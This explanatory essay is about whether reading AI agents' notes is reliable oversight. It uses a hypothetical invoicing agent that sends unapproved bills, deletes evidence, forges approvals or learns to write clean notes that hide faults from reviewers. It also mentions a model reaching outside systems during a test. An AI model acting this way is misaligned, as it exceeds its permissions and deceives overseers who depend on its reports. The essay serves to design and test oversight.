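### What a clean file is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 firms each use an invoicing agent, and that 1 per cent of the agents have a serious fault, such as a tendency to send bills nobody has approved. Suppose also that reading the agents' notes raises an alarm about 60 per cent of the faulty agents and 5 per cent of the sound ones.

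| | Faulty agents | Sound agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Clean reading | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,445 agents with clean readings, 40 are faulty, or about 0.42 per cent, so a clean reading cuts the chance of a fault by a little more than half. A reader who believes she would catch 99 per cent of faulty agents expects only one of them to have a clean reading, so she puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 9,406, or about 0.011 per cent. Her estimate is about one-fortieth of the actual figure, even if she understood every word of the notes.

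An alarm tells her much more. Of the 555 agents that raise one, 60 are faulty, or about 11 per cent. To compare the strength of the two results, she can divide how often each occurs among faulty agents by how often it occurs among sound ones:

```
alarm:          60% / 5%  = 12
clean reading:  40% / 95% ≈ 0.42
```

An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 12, while a clean reading divides them by only about 2.4.

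The difference is larger for an explicit note such as "Sent Birch's bill without approval, deleted the email". Suppose one in five faulty agents writes something like this, and one in a thousand sound agents does. Finding such a note raises the chance of a fault from 1 to 67 per cent, but not finding one lowers it only to 0.8 per cent, because a sound agent has little reason to write the note and a faulty agent can easily leave it out. The reader should still check who wrote the note, since someone could have planted it.

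### How reading can leave a firm worse off

Now suppose that a faulty agent costs its firm $100,000. A full audit costs $2,000 and catches any fault before it does harm. The bookkeeper can instead spend $150 to spot-check the agent's bills, which prevents three quarters of the harm.

If nobody reads the notes, the best policy is to spot-check every agent. A firm that reads the notes and judges them correctly will audit its agent after an alarm and continue the spot checks after a clean reading. At a 0.42 per cent chance of a fault, the checks prevent about $318 of expected harm, so they are worth their $150 cost. An overconfident firm that puts the chance at 0.011 per cent thinks the checks prevent only $8 of expected harm, and cancels them.

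| Policy for all 10,000 agents | Audits | Spot checks | Harm | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't read the notes | $0 | $1.5m | $2.5m | $400 |
| Read them and judge correctly | $1.1m | $1.4m | $1.0m | $353 |
| Read them and trust them too much | $1.1m | $0 | $4.0m | $511 |

Reading saves a well-informed firm $47 per agent, minus the cost of reading the notes. Overconfident firms, which cancel their checks, lose $111 per agent even though they catch 60 of the 100 faulty agents by reading. In a mix of the two kinds of firm, reading helps on average as long as fewer than about three in ten cancel their checks. Either argument can therefore be right, depending on how people behave.

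### How people respond to explanations

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people see an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to follow it. These experiments measure reliance on single answers, so they don't show whether people who read an agent's memory then drop other safeguards.

Even an accurate view of how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could also see the formula's weights. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, people who could see the weights of a formula with only two inputs were better at guessing its predictions. But in most experiments, people who could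 see the weights were less likely to correct the formula when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. When they added text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations improve people's decisions on questions where the AI is about as accurate as they are. In earlier studies that found a benefit, the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so anything that made them defer to it would have raised their scores. The 1,626 participants judged reviews of beer or books, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people got 89 per cent right when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw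 an explanation of the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. Explanations often helped when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong.

Recent studies have found much the same pattern with language models, even though they write more fluent explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual and mathematical questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. Explanations didn't improve accuracy, although neutral ones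 made people follow the AI more often. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, feedback that an overseer reading an agent's notes usually won't get.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared a model's actual reasoning with explanations written afterwards. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were probably too hard for them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each version of the test had 25 participants.

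| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the model's own reasoning made people accept more correct answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning, like one-sided arguments, persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so most of the differences between versions could be due to chance.

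The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they had played no part in producing the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an agent's notes by how helpful they seem.

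The same study weakens the argument for admitted opacity. People who saw no explanation still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so not seeing one didn't make them careful. A firm might come to trust an agent it can't read just because the agent has caused no trouble for six months.

Explanations can also help people catch errors. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues' *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school logic questions with help from an AI that got 60 per cent of them right. Participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5 per cent. The explanations also raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in scores was large and statistically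 significant. In another small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy at judging trustworthiness by about 29 per cent and their confidence by about 25 per cent.

When Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that people can check a verbal argument against the question. Similarly, the bookkeeper can check whether Birch usually pays on time, but not whether the agent waived Birch's late fee for that reason.

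These studies also suggest how to present notes so that people don't trust them too much. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or contradicted itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people checking facts with an AI cared most about the underlying evidence, whether or not they also saw explanations. A note that links to the original email may therefore be safer than one that gives a well-written reason. Reviewers could also read a case against the agent alongside the case for it. In Palod and colleagues' test, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw both.

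Asking reviewers which format they like is less reliable than testing whether they find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people correct and faulty reasoning in six formats. The most popular format stated a plan before carrying it out, but people found the planted error in 57.1 per cent of its faulty examples and wrongly reported errors in 19.2 per cent of its correct ones. With plain step-by-step reasoning, those figures were 95.5 and 7.7 per cent. The examples averaged about four steps, so people would probably miss more errors in an agent's long records.

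### Whether to explain an opaque model or replace it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand directly, instead of using opaque models and then trying to explain them. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, or it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong in even a tenth of cases, a user can't tell whether her own case is one of them. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives decision trees as an example of an understandable model and warns that such models sometimes predict less accurately. Rudin thinks people exaggerate this loss of accuracy.

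Nobody can yet build an agent out of decision trees that is as capable as today's agents. But the firm can take the most dangerous decision away from its agent. For example, an ordinary program could block any bill that the bookkeeper hasn't approved. The firm would understand that rule completely, even if it understood little about the agent.

Rudin's objection applies to a note that explains a past decision, but less to a working note such as "Invoices 1 to 340 sent".

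*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects to treating a model's reasoning text as an explanation, arguing that the text can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Even if that is true, the text could still be useful. In the worked example, a firm can find a fault without reading the notes, and reading them can't rule one out, but reading them still saves the firm money if it judges them correctly.

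It is also hard to say how unreliable reasoning text is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a common test of completeness passed other tests of faithfulness. To judge the text, a reader therefore has to decide which test comes closest to measuring what she wants to know.

Korbak and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) takes a position between these. It recommends monitoring a model's reasoning alongside other safety methods, while acknowledging that this monitoring will miss some misbehaviour. Training could easily make the reasoning less informative, so the paper also recommends that companies consider this risk when they decide how to develop their models. An overseer can follow this advice and still heed Barez and colleagues' warning by treating the text as evidence but not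 as a full explanation.

### Memory as one layer of an assurance argument

In industries where failures can kill people, safety engineers write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

For the invoicing agent, a poor safety case would state that someone had read the notes and found nothing wrong. A better one would rely on things that hold whatever the notes contain:

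- A separate program sends no bill without an approval that only the bookkeeper can create.
- The bookkeeper compares a sample of sent bills with her own list of approvals.
- The agent's account can pay out only a limited amount each day.

The firm can then add reading the notes as a way to notice trouble sooner. To test whether its argument for using the agent depends on the notes, it can cross out the part about them and see whether the rest is still sufficient.

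It also helps to decide in advance that the notes can be a reason to tighten the other safeguards but not to loosen them. This protects the firm from the error in the cost example, because a reader who trusts the notes too much can't cancel the spot checks. However, the firm will sometimes continue checks that it could safely have dropped.

Adding safeguards helps less if they fail on the same agents. Suppose the approval program stops 99 per cent of faulty agents and reading the notes catches 60 per cent. If the failures were unrelated, only 1% × 40% = 0.4 per cent of faulty agents would get past both. But an agent that found a way to forge approvals might also record its bills as approved. The notes would then look clean in the cases the program missed, and the full 1 per cent would get through.

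AI companies also describe their safeguards in layers. In December 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened sandboxing (the isolation of its models from other systems), network access and permissions in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. These controls can work even if nobody understands what a model has written. OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning, so readable text is one of several layers.

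### When each policy makes sense

Reading doubtful notes makes the most sense when faults usually leave traces in them and the firm has measured how many faults its reviewers catch. The firm can measure this by planting faults in test copies of the agent. If the reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted faults, they would probably catch between 50 and 70 per cent of similar ones. Real faults may be harder to find, because the firm can plant only those it has thought of.

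Admitted opacity is better when nobody can stop a reassuring report from being used to justify weakening the other safeguards. For example, a manager under pressure to cut costs might use six months of readings that found no problems as a reason to stop the spot checks. Admitted opacity can also be more practical when an approval program already makes the fault nearly impossible, or when the memory store is so large that reading it would take more work than it saves.

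A firm that accepts that its agents are opaque should still keep their records. Even if it takes no comfort from records that show no problems, it may need them after something goes wrong. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal from records that nobody had found reassuring beforehand.

### Training agents to write reassuring notes

A company could make its agents' notes almost worthless as evidence by rewarding the agents when reviewers find nothing wrong. An agent could earn the same reward by behaving better or by describing its misbehaviour more discreetly.

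Suppose that such training doesn't fix any of the 100 faulty agents in the worked example, but changes what all the agents write. Reviewers now raise alarms about 6 per cent of the faulty agents instead of 60, and 1 per cent of the sound ones instead of 5. The share of agents with clean readings rises from 94.5 to 99 per cent, which could be mistaken for progress even though just as many agents are faulty. Of the 9,895 agents with clean readings, 94 are faulty, or 0.95 per cent. A clean reading therefore hardly changes the chance of a fault, whereas before the training it cut that chance by more than half.

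Companies could cause this without meaning to. If they try several models or prompts and keep the one that raises the fewest alarms, they may be selecting for notes that leave out problems. Ordinary training could have a similar effect. Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations are so persuasive partly because companies train models to produce answers that satisfy people, though their experiment didn't test this.

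To avoid the problem, a company can keep reviewers' verdicts out of training and model selection. When it finds an incriminating note, it should look for the cause of the behaviour, because an agent that has only learned to leave out the note may still misbehave. It should also repeat the planted-fault test whenever it changes the model. If alarms become rarer but reviewers still catch as many planted faults, the agents may have improved, whereas if reviewers catch fewer, the agents may just have become better at writing clean notes.
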